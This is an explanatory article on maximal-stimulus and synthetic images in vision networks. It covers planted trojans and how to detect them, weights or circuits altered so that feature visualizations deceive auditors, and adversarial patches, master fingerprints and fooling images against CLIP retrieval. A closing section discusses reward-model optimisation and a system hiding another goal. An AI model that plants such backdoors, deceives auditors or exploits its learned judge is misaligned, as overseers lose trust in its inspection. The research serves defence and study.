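The closed-loop experiments suggest that neurons in the brain, like artificial units, can respond more strongly to unnatural images than to the natural ones researchers have shown them. An artificial unit that responds most strongly to an unnatural image has therefore not necessarily learned badly. A neuron in a monkey's visual cortex can respond most strongly to a strange mixture of parts, even though it belongs to a system that recognises objects well.

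A neuron, however, corresponds more closely to one of a network's internal units than to a classifier's output. A person judging that something is a bagel draws on the activity of many neurons, as well as on memory and context, and can also decide that a picture shows nothing in particular. The searches on monkeys scored pictures by how strongly a cell fired, so even a record response from a face-selective neuron wouldn't show that the animal saw a face.

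The closest human counterpart to a class score is a person's report of what they see, and nobody can compute its gradient. Trial and error is also slow with people: a session in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment had 130 trials, whereas SPOOF, the dot-by-dot search, tried 50,000 pictures for each class. The lack of known fooling images for people is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Showing people images optimized for a network is a useful but unequal test, because the search for those images did not use people's responses. Such images often fail to have the same effect on a second network as well. Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on how easily pictures can change what people see, since their classifiers only approximate human vision.

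There is still good evidence of a real difference between people and networks. People were not convinced by images that at least nine networks labelled alike, and metamers can look like noise to people even when their scores are not extreme. A fairer comparison would use people's answers to guide the search for images and let them answer "none of these", because a forced choice can make a faint resemblance look like recognition.

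## Testing the images against networks whose contents are known

The best-known success of these images is the dumbbell with a weightlifter's arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues used it to show how to check whether a network has learned the right features. A fork, they wrote, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour and size should not matter. They concluded that their network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person holding it, perhaps because every dumbbell in its training images had an arm attached.

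This is plausible, but they didn't report counting the training photographs or testing the network on dumbbells lying on a floor. The maximal-stimulus image could look the same whether the network fails on such photographs or labels them correctly. If it fails, the arm reveals a serious flaw, but if it labels them correctly, the arm is just extra evidence that raises the score, and the flaw hardly matters.

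The dumbbell images are one apparent success, and a single case can't show what fraction of a network's flaws appear in its images, or what fraction of the oddities in those images reflect real flaws. They are also a favourable case, because people recognise an arm at once and can guess why it is there. If a network relied on the grain of a particular camera's photographs, its images might just look noisy. Researchers can measure a success rate by planting the flaws themselves.

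### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with trojans. A trojan is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a network assign a certain class when a trigger appears. They planted 12 trojans of three types in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and chose the target classes at random so that the class would give no hint of the trigger.

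| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley face → bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | Fork → cicada | 31% to 43% |

To plant the trojans, they altered or relabelled some of the training photographs, one in 3,000 for patches and styles and about one in 1,500 for each natural object. They then trained the network for two more passes through the data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph. Each of the others works on only one class, so a strawberry makes the network label a red wolf as a goose but should not affect other animals. The natural objects are most like the dumbbell case, because the trigger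 is an ordinary part of the scene.

They compared nine ways of synthesising images, four of which use activation maximization. Two of the four maximise the target class's score, and the other two maximise the ten internal units that raise that score the most. In each pair, one method draws the image as a sum of waves and the other uses a CPPN, the kind of picture-drawing network that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. The other five methods look for something that changes a photograph's label to the target class. The most successful of these take patches from an image generator and adjust the generator until its patches work in many photographs and positions.

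Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They showed these to 100 people, who picked the trigger from eight options with similar colours or meanings, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

People using the best single method were right about the trigger 49% of the time, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a page for a later competition on the same benchmark. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 42% of the answers came from people who had identified the trigger. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best result overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

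Every method failed on the style trojans. If people were only guessing on those four, an overall score of 49% means they scored about 67% on the other eight. The average is therefore low partly because these methods can't show one type of trigger, and the images may be considerably more useful for finding objects and patches.

For maximal-stimulus images in the strict sense, the result depended on how the search drew the picture. Images of the target class drawn with a CPPN were among the most helpful, while those built from waves showed no convincing sign of success. Both methods maximised the same output of the same network, so failing to see a trigger in one image is poor evidence that the network has none. Images of internal units helped less than images of the class output, though the software also failed to produce some of them.

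Casper and colleagues caution that forcing people to choose an option can overstate success, as it can with fooling images, and that twelve trojans is a small sample. They add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find. This suggests that 49% is an optimistic estimate for ordinary debugging.

### Why the highest score can hide a trigger

A class output responds to everything the network uses as evidence for the class, so the image for "cicada" can reach a very high score by showing cicadas, without any fork. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow ran into this problem in the follow-up competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). They found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features, including trojans, behind the stronger features the network had learned from real members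 of the class. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded differences between the images, but the problem didn't disappear.

Two other entries dealt with it by penalising patches that resembled the target class. One of these, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, set a new record on the 12 original trojans. Style trojans remained hard to identify. The competition report suggests that current methods may be unable to make a style interpretable, that people may be unable to recognise these particular styles, or both.

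The competition also had four secret trojans, each triggered by a natural object. Entrants could use any means to identify them. The trojans made the network label images containing a spoon as "lawn mower", a carrot as "drum", a chair as "coho salmon" and a potted plant as "punching bag". Yun and colleagues found all four, as did Angus Nicolson. Tagade and Rumbelow, whose method is the closest to plain activation maximization with a weak prior, found three.

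These results look much better than 49%, but the entrants were specialists studying their own images, not members of the public answering a survey. Nicolson's method measures how sensitive a class score is to each of a long list of words, without producing any images. It then looks for words that affect the score in the trojaned network but not in an ordinary ImageNet network. Yun and colleagues also compared the network with a clean one. Someone looking for a flaw like the dumbbell's arm usually has no clean network to compare with, because every network trained on those photographs may have the same flaw.

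Researchers can also use synthetic images to find flaws that nobody planted. SNAFUE, one of the nine methods in the 2023 benchmark, starts with synthetic patches that change the label a network gives an image. It then searches about 265,000 natural pictures for those that produce the most similar internal activations, and pastes the best candidates into photographs to see whether they also change the label. In tests on a smaller network, ResNet-18, adding a picture of a young child to a photograph of a tandem bicycle could change the label to "tricycle", and adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could change it to "carton". Unlike the arm on the dumbbell, these effects were tested on photographs.

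Casper and colleagues tried SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For 963 pairs, the best natural picture changed the label to the target class in at least half of the test photographs. But when they tested the method on four known patch trojans and added the actual triggers to the collection of pictures, SNAFUE ranked the right trigger in its top ten for only two of them.

### Predicting how a unit responds

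Another way to test an image is to check whether it helps people predict how the network will respond to a new photograph. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for internal units of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit was a feature map, the output of one filter across the whole picture.

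1. Choose a feature map, and generate images that activate it as strongly and as weakly as possible.
2. Show a person up to nine images of each kind as references.
3. Show two new photographs, one that activates the feature map strongly and one that activates it weakly.
4. Ask which of the two activates it strongly.

In a second condition, the references were photographs from ImageNet that activated the feature map most and least. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance (50%). They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the questions they got right.

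A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, results were only slightly better for feature maps that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret, and the difference was not statistically significant.

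The synthetic images clearly contain true information about the network, because people couldn't have reached 82% without it. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible. They took the test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, and people would presumably do worse on two photographs that activate the unit moderately. The comparison also favours photographs somewhat, because the reference photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs and activated the unit strongly in the same way.

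Photographs that activate a unit may have several things in common, and a viewer can't tell which of them the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues argued that optimizing an image instead separates the causes of the response from things that merely occur alongside them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested people's understanding of such causes in 2021. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), the 2021 study found no evidence that a widely used kind of synthetic image improved this understanding more than simple alternatives did.

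Larger networks don't seem to remove the difficulty. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel put their main conclusion in the title of a later study, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which Geirhos and colleagues also cite as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of these images.

### The same class by a different route

Even when nobody has tampered with a network, its maximal-stimulus image can mislead if the high score comes from different units than the network uses for photographs. Suppose a network recognises cats in photographs through units that respond to paws, fur and ears. A good synthetic cat should activate the same units. If it gets a high "cat" score through other units, it shows that those units can also produce a high score, but not how the network normally recognises cats.

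Geirhos and colleagues checked this on an ordinary Inception V1, with images made by the wave-based method from *Feature Visualization*. They recorded the activations of every layer for photographs and for the synthetic image of each class. For each pair of inputs they compared, they ranked a layer's units by activation and measured how similar the two rankings were. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

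The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image might differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as edges and colours, but argue that it should match them in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

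They conclude that these images don't explain how networks process natural images, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Their similarity measure counts all the units in a layer, and photographs of the same class share floors, skies and lighting that a synthetic image may lack. An image could therefore activate the few units that matter most for "cat" and still have a low similarity score. The result is good evidence that the network as a whole processes the image differently from a photograph, but weaker evidence that the image shows the wrong features.

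Geirhos and colleagues recommend this comparison as a routine check on new methods. Failing it is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it doesn't prove that the method's images are reliable.

### What a maximum can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from a perfect search. If someone knows the minimum and maximum of a unit's output f(x) and has found the exact images that produce them, can they predict the output for a new image?

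Someone predicting a unit's output from the images that minimize and maximize it can always guess the midpoint between the minimum and maximum outputs, which is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the input is a single pixel, and two units both output 0 when it is black and 1 when it is white. The first stays at 0 until the pixel is mid-grey and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by mid-grey and then stays there. At mid-grey their outputs are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least one half for one of them.

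Knowing that the output never falls as the pixels get brighter doesn't help, because this is true of both units. The problem remains even if we only try to predict whether the output is nearer to its maximum or its minimum. Even for a weighted sum of several pixels, a search with limited pixel values pushes each pixel to one end of its range, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. A penalty on large pixel values can help in this case, because the best image is then proportional to the weights, as it was for the simplest classifier at the start.

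These theorems describe the worst case. They show that synthetic images can't provide a guarantee unless one already knows a lot about the network. The same reasoning extends to the most strongly activating photographs, so it gives no reason to prefer them. Synthetic images of trained networks are still informative, as the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows.

### Networks altered to produce false images

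A maximal-stimulus image can also mislead when someone has altered the network. This matters if a regulator or customer uses such images to inspect a network that another organisation trained. Geirhos and colleagues built two kinds of altered network to show that the images can be completely unrelated to how a network processes photographs.

The fooling circuit is a small group of added units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The circuit includes a detector E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. The new output is

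A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k),

where k is a number larger than any value of D or F. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the second equals F. For a synthetic image, the first equals D and the second is zero. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its preferred image produces a donut. The detector has an easy task, because a search that starts from noise never passes through anything resembling a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

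Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception V1, so that maximizing each class output produced the image for a different class. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the images show the Mona Lisa.

Their other method, which needs no detector, adds units that stay inactive on every natural image and switch on only when an activation is higher than any photograph can produce. Synthetic images usually reach such activations, as they did for CaffeNet's units in Xiao and Kreiman's experiments. With the added units, the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were nearly identical.

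The toy classifier for classes A and B shows how this works. Its score is 0.1 Σ s_i x_i, where s is the hidden pattern. Let t be any black-and-white drawing, written as plus and minus ones, and add this term to the score:

10 · max(0, 0.1 Σ (s_i + 2t_i) x_i − 200).

For a picture from class A, the sum inside the brackets averages about 50, with a standard deviation of about 22. The new term is therefore zero for all but roughly one picture in 100 billion, and accuracy doesn't change. A search from noise first moves towards the hidden pattern, as before. Once the pixels follow that pattern with a strength of about 0.2, the new term becomes nonzero. Its slope then outweighs that of the original term, and the search ends at the drawing in full contrast.

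### Tampering through training alone

Anyone who examines the network's layout can see extra units, so later researchers changed only the weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change which photographs activate a unit most strongly while keeping the network's outputs the same. Such photographs were the images that did better in Borowski and colleagues' test.

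One version of the attack lowers a unit's activations on its original top photographs. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, it replaced all the top photographs that Nanfack and colleagues show. Another version pushes chosen decoy photographs to the top. A third, called fairwashing, makes a unit's top photographs look balanced between groups of people while the network's decisions stay biased. Nanfack and colleagues report some success with all three. They also measured whether the original behaviour had moved to a different unit, which would have made the attack much less meaningful.

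Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, did the same for synthetic images. Their method reshapes the unit's output only in the region a search is likely to cross between the usual starting images and a target picture, so that the gradient there always points towards the target. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, for instance, about 0.5% of the original distance is left after 50 steps. A second part of the training objective keeps the network's activations on real images close to their original values.

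In one experiment, Bareeva and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 to try to make the images for its "wolf spider" output look like a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The resulting images showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, though not the whole composition. The network still separated wolf spiders from other classes almost perfectly. With weak manipulation, accuracy over all classes stayed at 76.07%, but the image didn't change. Stronger manipulation produced the false image, with accuracy at 75.13%. Very strong manipulation ruined the network's accuracy without making the image any more like the target.

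The table shows how little ordinary accuracy revealed about the tampering.

| Source | What changed | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Added fooling circuits | Inception V1 | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Added silent units | ResNet-50 | Not stated | No change |
| Nanfack and colleagues | Weights, to replace the top photographs | AlexNet | Less than half a point higher | 56.2% |
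| Bareeva and colleagues | Weights, to redirect the search | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.1% |

### Defences

An attacker needs control over the network and some knowledge of how the inspector will search. Bareeva and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what kind of starting image the inspector will use. Their proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked in experiments with random shifts and other common refinements. An inspector who starts from an unexpected image, such as a photograph, would presumably be more likely to avoid the altered region.

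Inspecting the layout can reveal added circuits and filters, but not changed weights. To deal with changed weights, Bareeva and colleagues propose a simple technique for recovering what a unit really responds to, and they report measurements showing that it works. Geirhos and colleagues recommend looking at strongly activating photographs alongside synthetic images, though they note that this evidence can be manipulated too, as Nanfack and colleagues have shown. They advise against relying on synthetic images to audit a network that someone else has trained, because they think the images can suggest ideas about a network but not confirm them. In the longer term, they would like networks to be structured so that such explanations are reliable.

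Even a network that no one has tampered with processes synthetic images differently from photographs, and detecting tampering doesn't solve that problem. Testing on photographs helps with both problems. If an image suggests that a network associates forks with cicadas, one can add forks to ordinary photographs and see whether the label changes. This can expose a false lead, whether it came from tampering or from the search that produced the image, but it can't find a trigger that the image never suggested.

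## Maximal-stimulus images as attacks on recognition systems

An attacker can use an image that looks nothing like its label if no one will check it or if the people who see it have no reason to object. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker is free to submit. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold up anything. A spammer can draw a picture from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can visibly crop or reframe the video, because the viewers want the attack to succeed.

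The strictest category allows only changes that nobody could notice even when comparing the image with the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need such changes and found no convincing case. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover, but they can usually use an obvious one instead.

Much of the research has nevertheless concentrated on subtle changes. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, describes small changes to a picture of a military tank that make a model call it an ambulance. Such an attack has to start from a particular picture and stay close to it. Without that limit, an attacker can prepare a single image in advance and use it against many scenes, people or search terms.

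### A sticker that outweighs the object

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier report "toaster" almost regardless of what else is in view. The search is activation maximization confined to a small region and averaged over many scenes:

p* = arg max over p of E[ log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

Here A rotates or resizes the patch p by a transformation t and pastes it into photograph x at location l. E averages over random photographs, locations and transformations, so the patch can't depend on one background. In a demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a sticker of the patch was placed near the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

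Brown and colleagues suggest that the sticker works because a training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label. The network therefore has to learn which object stands out most, and the sticker stands out more than any real object.

In the toy problem with 10,000 pixels, a small patch can outweigh the rest of the picture. An average class B picture has log-odds of −50 for class A. A patch of 200 pixels that follows the hidden pattern at full contrast adds 60 points, while the other 9,800 pixels contribute −49, for a total of +11. Such a patch covers 2% of the picture and changes the label of about 87% of class B pictures. A patch of the same size cut from a real class A picture adds only one point, and it would have to cover half the picture to change the label of a typical class B picture.

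Brown and colleagues found the same advantage over a real picture of the target, in this case a toaster. They pasted stickers of various sizes into random places in ImageNet photographs, using 400 photographs for each size, and compared them with a pasted photograph of a toaster. *Adversarial patch* (2018), a blog summary of the paper, describes the stickers as much better than the toaster photograph, and very successful at 10% of the image size when the attacker had access to the networks. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) repeated the comparison with ten random target classes, and optimised stickers again did better than a large pasted picture of the target.

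Later papers give exact success rates for related attacks.

- On small pictures of clothing, *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) reports that patches produced a chosen wrong label for 27% of pictures when they covered 2.0% of the area, 50% at 3.2% and 60% at 4.6%. Each patch was made for one picture and one position, which is easier than making a universal sticker.
- *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) describes patches that hide objects from a detector, a network that locates objects as well as naming them. Success was at most 50% for patches under about 2% of the image and over 90% at 5.8%, though this test used only eight images.
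- In *APRICOT* (2019), patches covering 5% to 25% of the image made detectors report a chosen object 23% to 50% of the time, when the attacker had access to the detector.

Brown and colleagues mostly attacked laboratory copies of five public ImageNet networks. They also tried the printed sticker on Demitasse, an image-recognition app from another developer. The sticker had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the view.

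Printed patches can work well at close range. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a detector's confidence that it saw a person was 0.68 with a 4-centimetre-wide patch and zero with an 11-centimetre one. Its confidence that it saw a potted plant was still 0.46 with the larger patch. But *REAP* (2023) tested patches on realistic images of over 14,000 traffic signs, and its results suggest that the threat may be smaller than people had believed and that success in simple simulations doesn't predict success in practice. An attacker also may not need a patch, because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a sticker for it and works in any light.

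### One fingerprint for many people

An image can fool a fingerprint reader without looking real to a person, as long as the software accepts it as a fingerprint. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues looked for synthetic prints that each match many people. Phones are the likely target because their small sensors capture only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if any one of them matches.

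Bontrager and colleagues trained an image generator on real fingerprints and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the generated print that matched the most people. The algorithm needed only the matching results. The generator was a useful image prior because fingerprint software commonly compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and the software found none in random noise.

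The researchers' main target was VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint-matching program. They ran it in the laboratory on stored scans and did not make a fake finger or attack a phone. The test covered 360 people whose prints had not been used in the search, with 12 partial prints each. The researchers then tried prints optimised on VeriFinger on two other programs, Bozorth3 and Innovatrics.

The security setting is the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches prints from two different fingers. Against 12 stored prints, an ordinary stranger's print has up to 12 times that chance of being accepted. The table gives the percentage of people whom a synthetic print matched.

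| False match rate | Ordinary print, at most | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.78% | 3.61% |
| 1% | 12% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% |

Bontrager and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic. They doubt any real system would use 1%, and expect 0.01% to reject too many legitimate users. At 0.1%, the synthetic print did about 19 times better than an ordinary one on VeriFinger, but only two to three times better on the other programs. At 0.01%, the synthetic print matched only four of the 360 people. An older method that computed the positions of minutiae but not a complete image did slightly better at 0.01% (1.88%) but much worse at 0.1% (6.6%).

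The training data also affected which software the prints could fool. A synthetic print based on inked fingerprints instead of sensor scans matched 23% of people on Bozorth3 at the 0.1% setting, but fewer than 1% on Innovatrics.

### One image for many captions

Image search engines can use CLIP to rank pictures by how well they match a typed phrase, so a picture that scores highly for many phrases could appear at the top of many searches. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for such pictures by maximising the lowest score across a set of captions, so that the picture would match all of them. They suggest that attackers might use these pictures to push down results on censored topics, advertise a rival product or fill results with nonsense. An attacker may be able to upload a picture through a web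 form, or wait for a search engine to collect it, without any human checking it.

In one test, the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own captions. A single noise-like image from an unconstrained gradient search scored 0.54 to 0.55 for all ten. Another image, which started from an existing picture and still resembled it, scored 0.45 to 0.49. A search without access to the model's weights reached 0.32 to 0.38.

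The same approach worked on ImageNet. A noise-like image optimised for 25 classes outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes when both were scored against the photograph's class name. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes. Freiberger and colleagues think the effect extended to these untargeted classes because many class names have related meanings.

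Researchers ran all these attacks in the laboratory on published CLIP models, not on a live search engine. Two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable. A CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable, and it scored the synthetic image about as high as real photographs.

### The gap between images and text

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the modality gap. CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions, which usually limits the similarity score of even well-matched pairs to about 0.3. They reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might have an embedding closer to the text region, and could then score higher than real photographs on many captions at once.

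Real paintings score at most about 0.3 for their own titles, so a single image could in principle match or beat them on many captions at once. Suppose ten captions have unrelated embeddings, at right angles to one another. A vector that points towards their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each of them. If each pair of captions has a similarity of c instead, this rises to √((1 + 9c)/10), which is 0.54 at c = 0.21. No single image could beat real paintings on ten such captions if the paintings scored close to 1.

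To test this explanation, Freiberger and colleagues shifted the image and text embeddings part of the way towards each other, by an amount chosen to preserve accuracy as far as possible. The noise-like image then outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, down from 99.92%. But when they optimised a new image against the shifted model, it outscored 63.2%. The gap between the embeddings probably makes the attack easier, but closing part of it doesn't stop an attacker who optimises a new image. The gap also doesn't explain the dotted images that scored highly on the image-only model DINOv3.

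Training CLIP to assign noise and synthetic images to a special label stopped the old fooling images from working, but a newly optimised one scored about as well as real photographs. New images had similarly fooled LeNet after retraining.

### Newer multimodal systems

Later work made the attack on image search much stronger. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) optimised one image on 100 random captions, and it became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other captions. No ordinary image came first for more than 102. They also tested their method on an image-to-image search system built by Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings. This test was closer to attacking a commercial product than the earlier tests on published models. Existing techniques for demoting ordinary images that appear in too many searches did not stop adversarial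 images aimed at a particular concept.

There is less evidence on models that answer questions about a picture in free text. These models typically process the picture with a pretrained vision encoder, and the attack that caused a tank to be identified as an ambulance targeted only that encoder. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that controlled lighting can disrupt such models in both real scenes and digital tests. However, according to *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), nobody had yet investigated adversarial patches against large models of this kind.

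Brown and colleagues' explanation suggests that the toaster sticker may be less effective against a model that can describe a whole scene. Such a model doesn't have to choose between a banana and a toaster, and could mention the banana and an odd sticker beside it. An attacker could still optimise a patch to produce a particular wrong answer.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Since many of these images look nothing like real data, an obvious defence is to detect unfamiliar inputs and refuse to label them. Its success depends largely on whether attackers must settle on a method before the defender acts. If they must, Gilmer and colleagues explain, the defender can collect examples and learn to recognise them. Freiberger and colleagues did this by training a network that distinguished their synthetic images from ordinary photographs with 99.01% accuracy, but they did not test it against images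 optimised to evade it. According to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), every defence its researchers had tested failed because, even if it blocked one kind of attack, it left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defence.

Borji measured how much that knowledge helps, using CIFAR-10 photographs that he had turned into coloured noise without changing the label the network gave them. Five people in a pilot study named only about 8% of the most heavily changed images correctly and mostly answered "cannot tell". Detectors based on the network's confidence, or on a related measure computed from its logits, flagged none of the images. A third detector, which measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the training photographs, flagged all of them.

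Borji then added that distance to the search as a penalty. Detection fell from 100% to zero, while the network kept the original label for at least 99% of the images. The images also evaded a second detector fitted to different photographs, so an attacker only needs to know the type of detector. Adversarial training didn't help, since the search still succeeded on a network that was 45% accurate under ordinary attack.

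*TriScore* (2026) reports a similar collapse for a detector that combines three kinds of evidence. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the classifier mislabelled and the detector also missed, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The columns differ in how much weight the attacker gives to evading detection.

| Classifier | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
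|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 31.0% |

When the attack puts no weight on evading the detector, the detector appears to protect Swin-T, a vision transformer, quite well. A small weight removes nearly all of that protection. A large weight makes the attack less effective, because the search does too little to fool the classifier. An evaluation that tried only the largest weight would therefore have made the defence look strong.

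One recent result is more favourable to the defender. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a network's answer stays stable when the image changes slightly. An attack designed to get past this check could fool the network or pass the check, but rarely both. The paper reports only one such attack and does not claim that the check is robust. A single failed attack should be treated with caution, because the multi-resolution defence also looked robust until others attacked it more skilfully.

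Detectors can also train on attacked images, as *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes. Proven limits on confidence, such as Meinke and Hein's, hold regardless of which attacks the designer tried, but only for images far from the training data. A photograph of a table with a banana and a sticker on it is still mostly ordinary, and a synthetic fingerprint has ridges like a real one, so either may be too close to the training data for such a limit to apply.

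## What the images imply about optimising a learned judge

An image classifier is one example of a learned judge, a program that has learned from examples how to rate things. Another is the reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Companies use reward models to train language models. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, disagree about how far a learned judge could stand in for human values, and one long-running argument about this has been over pictures of faces.

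### Noses, boredom and smiles

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human values are fragile, meaning that if a machine's goals leave out a single thing people care about, the future that best satisfies those goals may be worthless to us. In his example, a machine that valued good experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with repeats of one perfect moment.

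Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that the example only shows what happens when a whole component is missing. A face without a nose doesn't look human either, but systems that learn faces from photographs don't leave out noses. She showed eight computer-generated faces without hand-picking them, and said that almost none on the website they came from were visibly malformed, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values might forget boredom, but learning from a lot of data produces smaller errors.

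Grace also pointed out that people's values differ, so a machine whose values differed slightly from ours might be no worse than another person. The important questions are how large the difference is and how much of it is safe. She expected the difference to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produced a system that had some other goal and hid it.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that an AI system can work out what a face is, but objected that the most face-like thing it can find is not much like a human face.

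1. People train a judge on examples, and it rates new examples of the same kind accurately.
2. An AI system takes the judge's rating as its goal and looks for whatever gets the highest rating.
3. If the system can search widely enough, the option it finds is unlike any of the training examples.
4. Training never corrected the judge's ratings of such options, so they can be far from what people meant.
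5. The system therefore produces something that the judge rates very highly and that people don't want.

Grace's faces are evidence for the first step, and fooling images are evidence for the third and fourth. The two are compatible, since ResNet-50 labels photographs well but also assigns a label to scattered dots on a black background with nearly full confidence.

Nobody in the discussion had searched for the most face-like image, though one commenter expected it to look at least as strange as the DeepDream pictures. Experiments on other classes partly meet Soares's challenge, because a search on a robust classifier can produce images of recognisable animals. But those searches stayed within a fixed distance of their starting image.

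An earlier version of this dispute began when Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that a recogniser good enough for the job would be more accurate than people and would never confuse a smiley face with a happy person. Fooling images give a reason to doubt that answer, because classifiers that are accurate on photographs can still be fooled.

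Opinions on Grace's analogy did not simply follow how worried people were about AI. In a recorded conversation about her essay, Ronny Fernandez put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60% or 70%, assuming that people build AI with general human-level abilities, but thought her sections on values were the strongest. Ege Erdil was less worried than Grace but thought the fragility section was one of the weakest. He said the website tested its generator on exactly the task it was trained for, and that a better test would be to connect its model of faces to a very powerful optimiser and see whether the results were still faces.

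Fernandez also found that people are much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well than whether a picture looks like a face, which they can judge almost perfectly. A learned judge of plans could therefore reproduce people's mistakes as well as adding its own.

### Sampling good plans

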